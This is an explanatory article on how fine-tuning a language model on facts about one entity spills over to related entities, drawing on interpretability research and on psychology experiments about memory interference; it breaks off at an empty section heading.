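# How fine-tuning a language model on one entity changes what it knows and does elsewhere

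## How a language model holds facts about an entity, and how training changes them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Training on a vast body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and stores a good deal of factual knowledge in them. Developers often fine-tune the trained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to bring it up to date or change how it behaves. When the examples concern a single entity (a particular person, place, work or thing), the model's answers about other entities can also change, and sometimes its general behavior does too. Spillover is any such change outside the training material, whether or not it is wanted.

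A model holds its facts about Milan and Turin in largely the same weights, which makes spillover from one city to the other harder to prevent than if the facts were stored separately.

### From "Milan is in" to "Italy"

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Milan, country, Italy). A prompt like "Milan is in" gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. This format doesn't record dates or disputes, but it lets researchers test thousands of facts with a few sentence templates.

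Almost every current language model is a transformer. It cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and starts each token off with a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a few dozen layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector of token *i* after layer *ℓ* as

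$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* is the attention part's contribution and *m* the feed-forward part's. This running sum is the token's representation. After the last layer, the model converts the representation of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

To study how models produce answers, Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly, and about as many for the larger GPT-J, and disabled parts of the computation one at a time. In their account, applied to Milan, the feed-forward parts of the early layers add information associated with Milan to the representation at "Milan", a process called enrichment. The researchers translated such representations back into words. The one at "Joe Montana" in GPT-J yielded "quarterback", "NFL" and "football",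 and in the upper layers nearly half of the top fifty words had some connection with the subject, judging by Wikipedia. Disabling a run of early feed-forward parts in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88 per cent, while disabling attention cut it by less than 30 per cent. Names of several tokens need an extra step. In the Michael Jordan example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), the model first combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature, whose outgoing weights then bring up basketball.

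Meanwhile, the words "is in" pass information to the final token about what kind of answer the sentence needs, and in later layers attention extracts the matching attribute from the subject's enriched representation. Blocking the final token's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its access to the other words in somewhat earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. The extraction step does more than copy the top-ranked answer, since the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation.

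Some of the scoring hardly depends on Milan. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention part) that draw on the relation and barely on the subject, though this may be less true of larger models. After "is in", such heads would raise the scores of places in general, which is why wrong answers of the right type appear near the top. Whether the correct answer comes first therefore depends on its margin, the distance between its score and that of its strongest rival. In an invented example, Italy scores 14, Switzerland 11 and Austria 10, with nothing else close. The margin is 3, and softmax gives Italy about 94 per cent. If training on some other city lowers Italy's score by 1.6 and raises Switzerland's by the same amount, Switzerland becomes the top answer.

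It is less clear whether a fact has a definite location inside the model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single feed-forward neurons that respond to one entity across many prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of the best candidates for 200 famous entities were in the first six layers. Multiplying the activity of the neuron identified for Obama by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12 on the researchers' scale and left recall of facts about Trump at 0.996. Suppression had a similarly entity-specific effect for 131 of the 200 neurons, but the causal evidence was weaker in the other six models they tested.

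Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked instead how many layers must process the subject before the model can answer. The average was about six in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the starting vector, and there were often gaps between the necessary layers. For roughly 80 per cent of facts, they could also force the computation along a second, deeper route that gave the right answer, though nobody knows whether models normally use these routes. They also looked for a distinct stage at which the model has resolved the entity's identity, but detected it in only about one main path in ten. That casts doubt on one possible reconciliation of the evidence, in which one neuron signals which entity is meant and many layers then supply its attributes.

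### Why Turin lies close to Milan

Entities of the same kind have similar representations. This was already true of older word vectors, for which *Instantiation* (2018) reports an average similarity of 0.22 between entities in the same category and 0.05 between entities in different categories.

The cause seems to be the company that words keep. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, approximately

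$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where the numerator is the probability of finding the words together and the denominator is what it would be if they were independent. Simple word-embedding models learn the strongest patterns in this table. Milan and Turin both occur near "Italian", "euro" and "football", so their rows look alike and their vectors do too. Large language models show much the same geometry. It is also hard to disturb: when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the months still arranged themselves in a circle, because many other words vary with the season as well. By the same reasoning, Milan and Turin would probably end up as neighbours even if no sentence in the training text mentioned both.

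Categories also arise from word co-occurrence. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) showed that if words closer together in a tree of categories co-occur more often, the strongest directions of variation in their vectors separate broad kinds (plants from animals) and weaker ones separate finer kinds (birds from fish). They confirmed this pattern in word vectors and in the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

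Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, fitted linear maps from the representation of a member, such as Osaka, to that of its group, such as Japan. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right group for 68 per cent of places and 89 per cent of people. They worked best with only 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose representations have 3,000 to 5,000, which suggests that information about group membership takes up a small part of the representation. Editing this information can also change a model's answers. When the researchers subtracted "part of India" from the representation of the Indian city Silvassa and added "part of Japan", the model's answer changed to Japan. Such swaps succeeded for 67 per cent of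 places but only 35 per cent of research topics, and an attempt to change LeBron James's sport to tennis failed.

Identity can be encoded in even less space. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, showed that 20 dimensions of Llama-2-7B's representations were enough to tell mentions of different entities apart with a score of 0.90 out of 1, only 3 per cent below the score with all 4,096. The researchers used the entity labels to choose those 20 dimensions, so the result shows that a compact code exists but not how much the model relies on it. A 20-dimensional space has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so the representations of thousands of entities within it must overlap.

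Researchers often treat a feed-forward layer as an associative memory, in which the subject's representation acts as a key for retrieving what goes with that subject. Milan and Turin have similar keys, so changing what the layer returns for one will, to some degree, change what it returns for the other.

### How training changes the weights

Suppose a developer wants the model to place Milan in Switzerland and trains it on the sentence "Milan is in Switzerland". The model computes a probability for "Switzerland" after "Milan is in", and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a low probability means a large loss. Calculus gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These rates together form the gradient, and gradient descent takes a small step against it:

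$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over all the examples, often several times. The loss depends only on the training sentences. If the smallest change to the weights that makes "Switzerland" more likely after "Milan is in" also makes it more likely after "Turin is in", nothing in the formula prevents that.

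Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, for each of some of the weight matrices, so that *W* becomes *W* + *BA*. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000, under 1 per cent as many, which saves a lot of memory. The low rank limits the number of independent directions in which a layer's output can change, but not the number of prompts on which it changes. An adapter trained on Milan is still applied to prompts about Turin.

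Knowledge editing tries to change one chosen fact. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT calculate a change to a few feed-forward matrices so that the subject's key retrieves the new object. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, the simplest possible correction. The best places to edit are often not where tracing methods locate the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because several layers may have to transform the entity's representation before the model can answer, and an edit can succeed at any of them, regardless of where the fact is stored.

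### Where a newly trained fact ends up

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) switched between a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, token by token, as it processed a sentence. Grafting preserves what the model has already computed, which earlier methods erased by overwriting representations partway through.

One study fine-tuned four small models (versions of Llama 3, Gemma, GPT-2 and Pythia) on roughly 10,000 templated texts about 1,000 invented films with real actors. Each test sentence named one actor and stopped just before the co-star's name, and the model was scored correct if the right name was among its top five next tokens. When the models used the fine-tuned weights at only two positions, the first actor's name and the final token, and the original weights elsewhere, they did nearly as well as with the fine-tuned weights throughout. When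 they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two positions, accuracy fell close to zero.

So a new fact can enter at two points, while the model processes the entity (enrichment) and just before it answers (recall). Sometimes one is enough. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, reports 53 per cent accuracy for Gemma with recall alone, against 100 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 28 per cent for GPT-2 XL with enrichment alone. In Gemma and Llama, the recall route ran mainly through the feed-forward parts of the last layers and the matrix that writes attention's output. The two-position result also held when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, but each route alone was weaker. The models were small and the sentences mostly artificial, and larger models may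 use the two routes differently.

The division between the enrichment and recall routes probably matters for spillover. Because attention only carries information forwards, the representation at "Milan" is the same whether the next words are "is in" or "has a population of", so a change on the enrichment route is present in every sentence that opens with Milan. A change on the recall route occurs close to the answer, and may show up only when the preceding words lead to the answer much as they did in training. The grafting experiments did not test this, because each question needed only one fact.

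### What ought to change when Milan moves

Once the model places Milan in Switzerland, some of its other answers should change. It should now give the city's currency as the Swiss franc and describe La Scala as a Swiss opera house. Changes that follow logically from an edited fact are called its ripple effects. A model that still gives the euro has learned the new statement but not what follows from it. Models can miss even the most obvious consequences. Nief and colleagues based part of their study on the "reversal curse", in which models trained on sentences saying that one actor starred with another do not learn to complete the same fact with the names reversed.

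If an edit moves Milan to Switzerland, the model should still put the city's population at about 1.4 million and give the same age for its cathedral. These facts are at risk because they share a subject with the edited fact, and therefore a key. It isn't always clear which facts should change with the edit. For example, it is debatable whether Milan would still be the capital of Lombardy. Anyone who builds a test has to decide such cases or leave them out.

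Training a model on Milan's country should not change anything unrelated to that fact, such as which country Turin is in, what currency Japan uses, or how carefully the model answers a medical question. Of these, the fact about Turin is the most likely to change, because Turin's key is close to Milan's. A change in the medical answers would be much harder to explain by similar keys. Training can also cause more general damage. In the first version of their study, Nief and colleagues encountered catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities under new training. They responded by lowering the learning rate and mixing web text and film reviews into the training examples. The overall pattern remained, but each route on its own then recovered less of what the models had learned about the films.

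## What experiments on human memory show about related memories

People also forget old things when they learn new ones, and psychologists have measured the effect since the 1890s. MacLeod's *Interference theory*, a history of the field, starts with an 1893 experiment in which John Bergström timed people sorting 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card. After he rearranged the piles, they sorted the reshuffled deck considerably more slowly and kept putting cards where they used to go. They slowed down almost not at all with a second deck that had different words or pictures, so tiredness wasn't the reason.

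Most later work on interference used pairs of words. In a paired-associate experiment, someone learns a list of pairs such as "sick–push" and must then supply the target, "push", on seeing the cue, "sick". They then learn a second list. Psychologists label the first pair A-B and use new letters for the words that change in the second. "Sick–shove" is A-D because only the target is new, "ill–push" is C-B because only the cue is new, and "ill–shove" is C-D because both are new. The notation doesn't show how closely a new word is related to the old one, so "sick–lamp" is also A-D.

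Suppose people learn the pair "sick–push", then "sick–lamp", and are later shown "sick" and asked for one of the two words. If they recall "push" less often than people whose second pair was unrelated, the later learning has caused retroactive interference. If learning "sick–push" first makes "lamp" harder to recall, the interference is proactive. Kliegl and Bäuml (2021) report in *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* that both effects are typical when the cue stays the same and the target changes. Learning one pair can also improve recall of another, which psychologists call facilitation.

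For the first half of the twentieth century, researchers mostly studied retroactive interference. Benton Underwood shifted their attention to the effects of earlier learning in 1957 by collecting studies in which people recalled a list 24 hours after learning it. The more lists they had learned beforehand, the less they recalled. Participants in earlier research had nearly always learned several lists, so Underwood concluded that published rates of forgetting were perhaps three times too high.

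### Osgood's surface

Some early experiments supported the intuition that people confuse similar things. In 1920 Robinson had 15 people memorise four-digit numbers and then spend three minutes on one of five activities. Memorising more four-digit numbers considerably impaired their recall of the original ones, while multiplying such numbers or reading prose impaired it much less. But greater similarity doesn't always do more harm, since studying a word pair such as "sick–push" a second time helps people remember it.

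In 1949 Charles Osgood proposed resolving this paradox by treating the similarity of the cues and the similarity of the targets as separate quantities. He drew the result as a surface over a square, with cue similarity along one side, target similarity along the other, and height showing help or harm to memory. *Semantic relatedness retroactively boosts memory and promotes memory interdependence across episodes* (Antony, Romero and colleagues, 2022) explains the reasoning behind three of the surface's edges. When the cue stays the same, an unrelated target does harm and an identical one helps, so harm must turn into help somewhere in between. When the target is unrelated, the harm fades as the cue changes too, because the second pair becomes a separate thing to learn. When the target stays the same, a new cue does no harm, and the benefit grows as the new cue becomes more similar to the old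 one.

Osgood's surface was a drawing, but a simple formula with the same three edges is

$$h = c\,(2t - 1)$$

where *c* is the similarity of the cues and *t* that of the targets, both running from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. Positive values of *h* mean help and negative values mean harm. Cue similarity then controls how strongly the second pair acts on the first, and target similarity controls whether the effect is good or bad. (The crossover at *t* = ½ is arbitrary. Osgood argued only that there had to be one.) Osgood had little evidence about the middle of the surface, where both words change but stay related, and most of it remained untested for some seventy years.

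### Testing the surface on a thousand students

Antony and colleagues ran five experiments with 200 students in each. Every student first learned 45 base pairs of short words, each made up of a cue and an unrelated target, such as "sick–push". In four of the experiments, students practised each pair until they had recalled it correctly once. They then learned a second list of 36 pairs in the same way. Nine of these repeated a base pair, nine had a new target, nine had a new cue, and nine had both words new. The other nine base pairs had no counterpart in the second list and served as the control. The researchers rotated the base pairs so that each served in each condition for 40 students, which kept differences in difficulty between pairs from skewing the comparison. The test came five minutes or 48 hours after the second list.

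The new words varied in how closely they were related to the old ones. One set contained only closely related pairs, which the researchers measured by how often people say one word on hearing the other. In the weakest pair, 3 per cent of people said "holy" on hearing "pious", and in the strongest, 96 per cent said "cow" on hearing "moo". For the other set, the researchers used GloVe, a collection of word vectors trained on web text. The cosine similarities between paired words ran from −0.14 to 0.95, and the set included pairs with no evident connection, such as "sap" and "laugh", and close ones, such as "blue" and "red".

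The table gives recall of the old pairs in each condition, relative to the control pairs.

| Word set and delay | New target (sick–shove) | New cue (ill–push) | Both new (ill–shove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relations, 5 minutes | help | help | no difference |
| Close relations, 48 hours | help | help | help |
| Wide range, 5 minutes | harm | no difference | no difference |
| Wide range, 48 hours | help | help | no difference |
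| Close relations, 48 hours, study without recall practice | help | help | help |

Learning something related usually helped people remember what they had learned before. Only one condition did worse than the control. It combined a new target, a wide range of words and a short delay, and even there the least related words caused the drop. The harm shrank to nothing as the new target became more closely related to the old one. After 48 hours, unrelated targets no longer did any harm, and closely related ones helped.

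That much fits Osgood's prediction for a constant cue, but the similarity of the cues mattered less than he expected. When the target stayed the same, old pairs generally benefited, but the benefit did not grow significantly in any single experiment as the cues became more alike. When the researchers pooled the experiments with the same delay, they did find a relation between cue similarity and the benefit, though it was weaker than the one for targets. When both words were new, old pairs benefited only after 48 hours and only in the set with close relations.

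Antony and colleagues attribute the benefits to reminding. A student who sees "sick–shove" thinks back to "sick–push", which gives them extra practice on the old pair and links the two pairs. In three of the four main experiments, students were more likely to remember both targets or forget both when the targets were closely related; in the fourth, scores were near the maximum. Related targets did not lead students to give the second-list word by mistake more often, which might have happened if the two memories had merged. Students needed fewer rounds to learn related pairs and so saw less of the potentially interfering material, but the main relations between relatedness and recall remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

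Nobody asked these students whether they had thought back to the old pair, so we can only infer that they did. Kliegl and Bäuml review other experiments in which people had to report, while learning the second list, whether a target had changed and what the old one was. Noticing the change and remembering it at the test could prevent interference and even produce facilitation. In one brain-imaging study they discuss, people recalled the old pair better when their hippocampus, which binds together the parts of an experience, had been more active while they learned the new pair.

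The comparison with control pairs can miss a general loss of recall. The control pairs came from the same base list, and students also learned 36 other pairs before being tested on them. If learning any second list lowers recall of everything in the first, it lowers recall of the control pairs too, and the comparison shows no difference. Some evidence supports a general effect like this. MacLeod cites a 1964 experiment by McGovern in which people recalled less after learning a second list of entirely new pairs than after learning no second list. Such an effect would extend to memories that have little in common with the new material.

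### When the earlier memory affects the later one

*Semantic relatedness proactively benefits learning, memory, and interdependence across episodes* (Bennion, Phong and colleagues, 2024) reversed the order of the lists. In four experiments with the same two word sets and the same delays, 800 students learned the 36 variant pairs first and the 45 base pairs second. The researchers measured how the first list affected memory of the second.

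The averages were similar to those for retroactive effects. Memory was worse than in the control condition only when the target had changed, the words covered a wide range and the delay was five minutes. After 48 hours, an earlier pair from the set with close relations helped memory for the later pair, whether the two pairs differed in cue, target or both.

With the wide range of words and a 48-hour delay, pairs with a changed target did no better or worse than the control pairs overall, because the least related third did worse and the most related third did better. Relatedness accounted for 36 per cent of the variation among the pairs. This showed Osgood's crossover from harm to help within a single experiment, whereas Antony and colleagues could see it only by comparing experiments. The same reversal occurred when the cue changed and the target stayed the same, although Osgood had expected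 no harm in that case. Among the closely related words tested after 48 hours, however, a changed target helped on average, but the degree of relatedness made no detectable difference.

Bennion and colleagues compared their 48-hour results with those of the earlier study and found that when related learning helped, it helped the pairs students had learned first more than the pairs they had learned second. The reminding account would explain this, because thinking back gives extra practice only to the earlier pair. The researchers did not assign students to the two studies at random, which weakens the comparison. In a further experiment with 200 students, they found no sign that the order of the final tests could explain the difference.

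Bennion and colleagues think interference dominated twentieth-century theories of forgetting partly because researchers favoured short delays and unrelated words. Both studies found interference most clearly under those conditions.

### Several facts about one thing

Outside the laboratory, a cue seldom has just one or two targets. In 1974 John Anderson had people learn sentences that placed people in locations, like "The lawyer is in the park". The more sentences a person or place appeared in, the longer participants took to decide whether they had learned a particular sentence that mentioned it. Psychologists call this the fan effect, because they picture the facts as lines fanning out from a concept. The usual explanation is that the mind has limited resources for each cue and must divide them among everything linked to it.

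Interference can slow recall even when nothing is forgotten. In 1981 Anderson gave people extra study of the interfering material until they recalled it as well as the control material, but they still responded more slowly. Learning made-up facts about a famous person also slows people down when they confirm true facts they already knew about that person. How much each additional fact interferes depends on the circumstances, and psychologists disagree about why. In *The Fan Effect* (1999), Radvansky responds to one proposed explanation for this variation.

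Recalling one thing can make related things harder to recall. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* (Hulbert and Michael Anderson, 2020) describes the standard demonstration of this effect, called retrieval-induced forgetting. People study pairs of a category and one of its members, such as "food–bread", "food–cherry" and "drinks–scotch". They then practise recalling some members of some categories, with prompts like "food–b__". On the final test they recall "bread" well, but they do worse on "cherry" than on "scotch", even though they practised neither of those two.

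There are two main explanations. According to the blocking account, practice makes "bread" so strong that it comes to mind first and interferes with recalling "cherry", but the memory of "cherry" is no weaker. According to the inhibition account, "cherry" comes to mind during practice on "food–b__", and the mind suppresses it to reach "bread", which leaves "cherry" weaker whatever the cue. A new cue should help to decide between them. If "bread" is only blocking "cherry", the prompt "red–c__" should restore recall of "cherry", since bread isn't red.

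Hulbert and Anderson applied this test to ordinary retroactive interference. They had 32 students learn pairs like "moss–north", then pairs with an unrelated target, like "moss–damp", and then practise recalling "damp" up to 12 times. Practice reduced recall of the old targets by an average of 17 per cent when the cue was the original one, "moss", and by 12 per cent when it was a new one, "direction–n__". The difference was not statistically reliable, so blocking by "damp" may account for little of the loss. Practising 12 times did not do significantly more damage than practising once.

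The inhibition account also implies that rereading "moss–damp" should do less harm than recalling "damp", because rereading doesn't require suppressing a competing word. In a second experiment with 64 students, recall practice again impaired memory when the new cues were used, and rereading did not. But the difference between the two groups across both types of cue was not statistically significant, so the experiment supports the account less strongly than those results suggest.

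Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, discuss experiments in which recalling one memory weakened the brain's activity patterns for its competitors, as the inhibition account predicts. They still consider the mechanism open to debate, because some of the signals are not specific to inhibition and other accounts explain the same forgetting. One of these accounts is that people recall things best when their surroundings and state of mind resemble those in which they learned them, and a period of practice between learning and recall may change both.

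### Lost or only out of reach

When "sick" no longer brings "push" to mind, the memory may be gone, or the cue may no longer lead to it. In 1940 Melton and Irwin found that with more practice on a second list, people forgot more of the first but gave second-list answers by mistake less often. If competition from the new answers were the only cause of forgetting, these mistakes should have become more common. Melton and Irwin concluded that people also unlearn old pairs while they learn new ones.

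Barnes and Underwood followed this up in 1959 by asking people for both targets, so they did not have to choose. Recall of the old targets still fell as people practiced the new ones, which is hard to explain by competition for a single answer alone. Barnes and Underwood still believed that the tendency to give the old answer had weakened, not that the memory itself had disappeared.

Other evidence points more towards lost access. In 1948 Underwood found that people recalled a second list better than the first after five hours but recalled the two equally well after two days, because they had forgotten part of the second list and none of the first. A hint given at the test, after people have finished studying, can also undo interference. In 1972 Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle gave people three sets of three outdoor games to remember, followed by a set of three indoor games. People who heard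 about the change only at the test avoided the usual build-up of proactive interference, which still affected those who never heard about it.

The results also depend on the type of test. In 1978, Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a road accident and later asked some of them a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. These people were more likely than the others to pick the wrong sign when given a choice between the two, and the researchers took this to mean that the question had altered the memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza later offered a choice between the original item and a new one, and found no evidence that misleading information had impaired memory of the original.

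Other kinds of learner, such as neural networks, may not behave in the same way. Training on "Milan–Switzerland" keeps the cue of "Milan–Italy" but changes its target, the arrangement most likely to harm people's memory. Compared with "Turin–Italy", both words of the new pair are different but related, and Antony and colleagues never found harm in that arrangement. People's memory of the old pair may be unharmed because they can think back to it or recognise the new pair as separate. For a learner that does neither, related material might do more harm than unrelated material. If the learner stops giving an old answer, repeating the original question will not show whether the knowledge is gone, because a new cue, a choice between alternatives or a short period of relearning might still bring it back.

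## Where human and neural-network interference agree and differ

In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a neural network two sets of sums, one after the other, much as earlier researchers had given people two lists of word pairs. The network trained on 17 sums that add one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then only on 17 that add two. As French reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five rounds of training on the new ones. After five more rounds it was 1 per cent, and by 15 rounds it was zero. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

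In Barnes and Underwood's experiment, people learned new targets for old cues. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares their results with those of a network given a version of the same task. People could still recall more than half of the old targets when they had finished learning the new ones. The network lost almost all of the old targets before it gave a single new one correctly, even though part of its input indicated whether the old or the new target was wanted.

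French attributes most of the damage to overlap between internal representations, which also puts answers about Turin at risk when a model trains on Milan. Several researchers reduced the forgetting by making the representations overlap less, for instance by keeping only a few units active. But their networks then tended to generalise less well, because overlap also lets a network apply what it has learned about one thing to another.

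Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that got every old question wrong could often relearn the old material very quickly, though later researchers found cases where more of the old learning was lost. In McRae and Hetherington's experiments, pretraining networks on random samples from a highly regular domain eliminated catastrophic interference when the networks later learned more from that domain. Language models are pretrained extensively before fine-tuning, so results from a network trained only on 17 sums probably exaggerate the danger to them.

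Catastrophic interference can also occur in people and animals. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people who learned one movement task after another showed catastrophic interference under some conditions and none under others. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They took as long to adjust to the second change as to the first, as if they had retained nothing of the original interval. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

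### A fast store and a slow store

McClelland and colleagues wanted to explain why people usually avoid catastrophic interference. They started from patients with damage to the hippocampus, who struggle to form new memories and lose recent ones, sometimes going back 15 years or more, but keep older ones. According to their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, then replays it to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which changes its connections a little each time. Because replay mixes new experiences with other ones, the neocortex can learn from the new experiences without losing older memories.

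They illustrated the argument with a small network, first built by David Rumelhart, that learns facts about plants and animals, such as "a robin can fly". After 500 passes through the facts, its representations of robins and canaries were close together. The researchers then added one new fact, that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the old ones. The network gave sparrows a representation like those of the other birds and correctly answered questions it had never trained on about what sparrows have and can do.

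The same overlap caused interference when the researchers taught the network about penguins, which are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they presented the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimming and flightless. Its answers about birds became much worse, while its answers about fish improved slightly because fish do swim and don't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the rest of the material, the network learned them far more slowly but with very little interference.

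Teaching the network about penguins alone also changes its answers about other animals, and the fish example shows that the same change can correct one answer while spoiling another. Fine-tuning a language model only on Milan resembles this. The model has no hippocampus to replay what it knew about Turin, so the developer has to include the old material in the training data.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, updated the theory with newer evidence. When rodents rest or sleep, their hippocampal cells repeat the firing sequences of recent experiences about 20 times faster than the original, and disrupting the bursts of activity that carry these replays impairs rats' long-term memory. Kumaran and colleagues also qualified the claim that the neocortex has to learn slowly, since it seems to learn much faster when new information fits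 what it already holds. If fine-tuning works in the same way, a new tram line in Milan should be easier to add safely than Milan's move to Switzerland.

### Plants on a ring

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave people and networks the same task. The 305 people in their analysis learned where six imaginary plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. A fixed rule linked the seasons. For one person, every plant's winter position might be 120 degrees clockwise from its summer position. People gave a plant's summer position, saw the correct one and then gave its winter position, so anyone who had worked out the rule could apply it without memorising the winter positions.

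After 120 trials of this (task A), they had 120 trials with six new plants (task B). Nobody told them that a new task had begun. The rule stayed the same for about a third of them, shifted by 30 degrees for another third and shifted by 180 degrees for the rest. Everyone then returned to the plants of task A, this time without feedback on winter positions. For each person, a small two-layer network trained on the same plants in the same order.

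Task B was easier to start when its rule was more similar to task A's. The networks placed the new plants in winter as accurately as the old ones when the rule was unchanged, somewhat less accurately after a 30-degree shift, and much less accurately after a 180-degree shift. People also did better with an unchanged rule or a 30-degree shift than with a 180-degree shift.

When they returned to task A, networks that had learned the 30-degree shift showed interference, applying the new rule to the old plants, while those that had learned the 180-degree shift went back to the original rule. People showed the same pattern less sharply. Their estimated probability of using the new rule on the old plants was between 0.08 and 0.31 higher in the 30-degree group than in the 180-degree group.

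The researchers could see why in the networks' hidden layers. Each plant produces a pattern of activity in the hidden layer, and after task A the patterns for the six plants lay in a plane, a two-dimensional subspace of all the patterns the layer could produce. After a 30-degree shift, the new plants' patterns lay in the same plane. The weights that convert points in that plane to winter positions had to change for the new rule, which also moved the old plants' winter positions. After a 180-degree shift, the new plants' patterns lay in a separate plane at 90 degrees to the old one, so the network could learn their rule without disturbing the old plants' positions. It had to form this plane first, which would explain why it was slow to start learning.

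A short calculation shows what is special about 180 degrees. The network has to produce a summer and a winter position for each plant. Take one plant from each task, with summer positions an angle *a* apart and rules that differ by *δ*. The cosine similarity of the two required outputs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos a + \cos(a+\delta)\right] = \cos\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\cos\!\left(a+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

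When *δ* is 30 degrees, the similarity can be as high as 0.97. When *δ* is 180 degrees, it is zero for every pair of plants, because the winter positions cancel out any similarity between the summer positions. The dissimilar rule was therefore mathematically unrelated to the old one, whereas facts about two Italian cities are probably at least slightly related. Holton and colleagues did not test shifts in between, such as 90 degrees, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly interference fades as rules diverge.

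### Lumpers and splitters

The average for the 30-degree group hid two kinds of people. Of the 80 who had learned the second rule, 38 mostly applied it to the old plants, and 42 mostly went back to the original rule. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters, after Darwin's names for naturalists who merge species and those who divide them.

Lumpers adapted to task B more easily than splitters. They were also better at placing a plant whose winter position they had never seen, with an accuracy of 0.81 against 0.69 for splitters (where 1 is perfect). But they were worse at remembering individual summer positions, which could not be worked out from a rule. At the end, they correctly recalled whether a plant had first appeared in task A or task B 76 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for splitters.

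The researchers could produce both profiles in networks by changing the size of the starting weights. Small starting weights lead to rich learning, in which the network builds compact representations around the structure of the task. Large ones lead to lazy learning, in which the network relies mostly on the random, well-separated representations it started with. After a 30-degree shift, rich networks always used the new rule on the old plants, while lazy networks did so about 20 per cent of the time. The angle between the planes for the two tasks was half a degree in rich networks and 75 degrees in lazy ones. Like the splitters, the lazy networks had less interference but generalised poorly.

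Humans and networks match only in behaviour. Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity, and they know of nothing in the brain that corresponds to the size of a network's starting weights. They also leave open whether the same principles hold in the deeper networks of modern AI. Pretraining has already organised a language model's weights before fine-tuning starts, so it isn't obvious which kind of learning, if either, describes fine-tuning.

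The result also seems to conflict with the word-pair experiments of Antony and colleagues, in which related material usually helped people remember. One difference is that a single rule governed all the plants, so a person who updated the rule changed every winter answer at once, whereas no such rule connected the word pairs. Another is that the plant experiment took about 35 minutes, while the benefits in the word-pair experiments were more widespread after 48 hours than after five minutes.

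Similarity between two tasks doesn't always help people at the start of learning, either. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) had 54 people learn two tasks in alternation. In one, people used the amounts of water and light to predict whether a seed would grow, and in the other they used its position on a screen. People whose two tasks had the same underlying structure got 60 per cent right during training, compared with 67 per cent for people whose tasks had different structures. By the later test, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Magnetic recordings of brain activity suggested that people in the same-structure group represented the two tasks alike at first and separated them later.

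Menghi and colleagues then trained networks and varied how similar the inputs to the two tasks were. Shared structure made no difference when the inputs were completely separate, slowed learning when they partly overlapped, and greatly sped it up when they were identical. They suggest their results differ from Holton and colleagues' because they alternated the tasks instead of teaching one before the other. Mixing may therefore protect old knowledge, as it did with the penguins, but still slow the learning of two similar things that a model has to keep apart.

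### Interference inside a prompt

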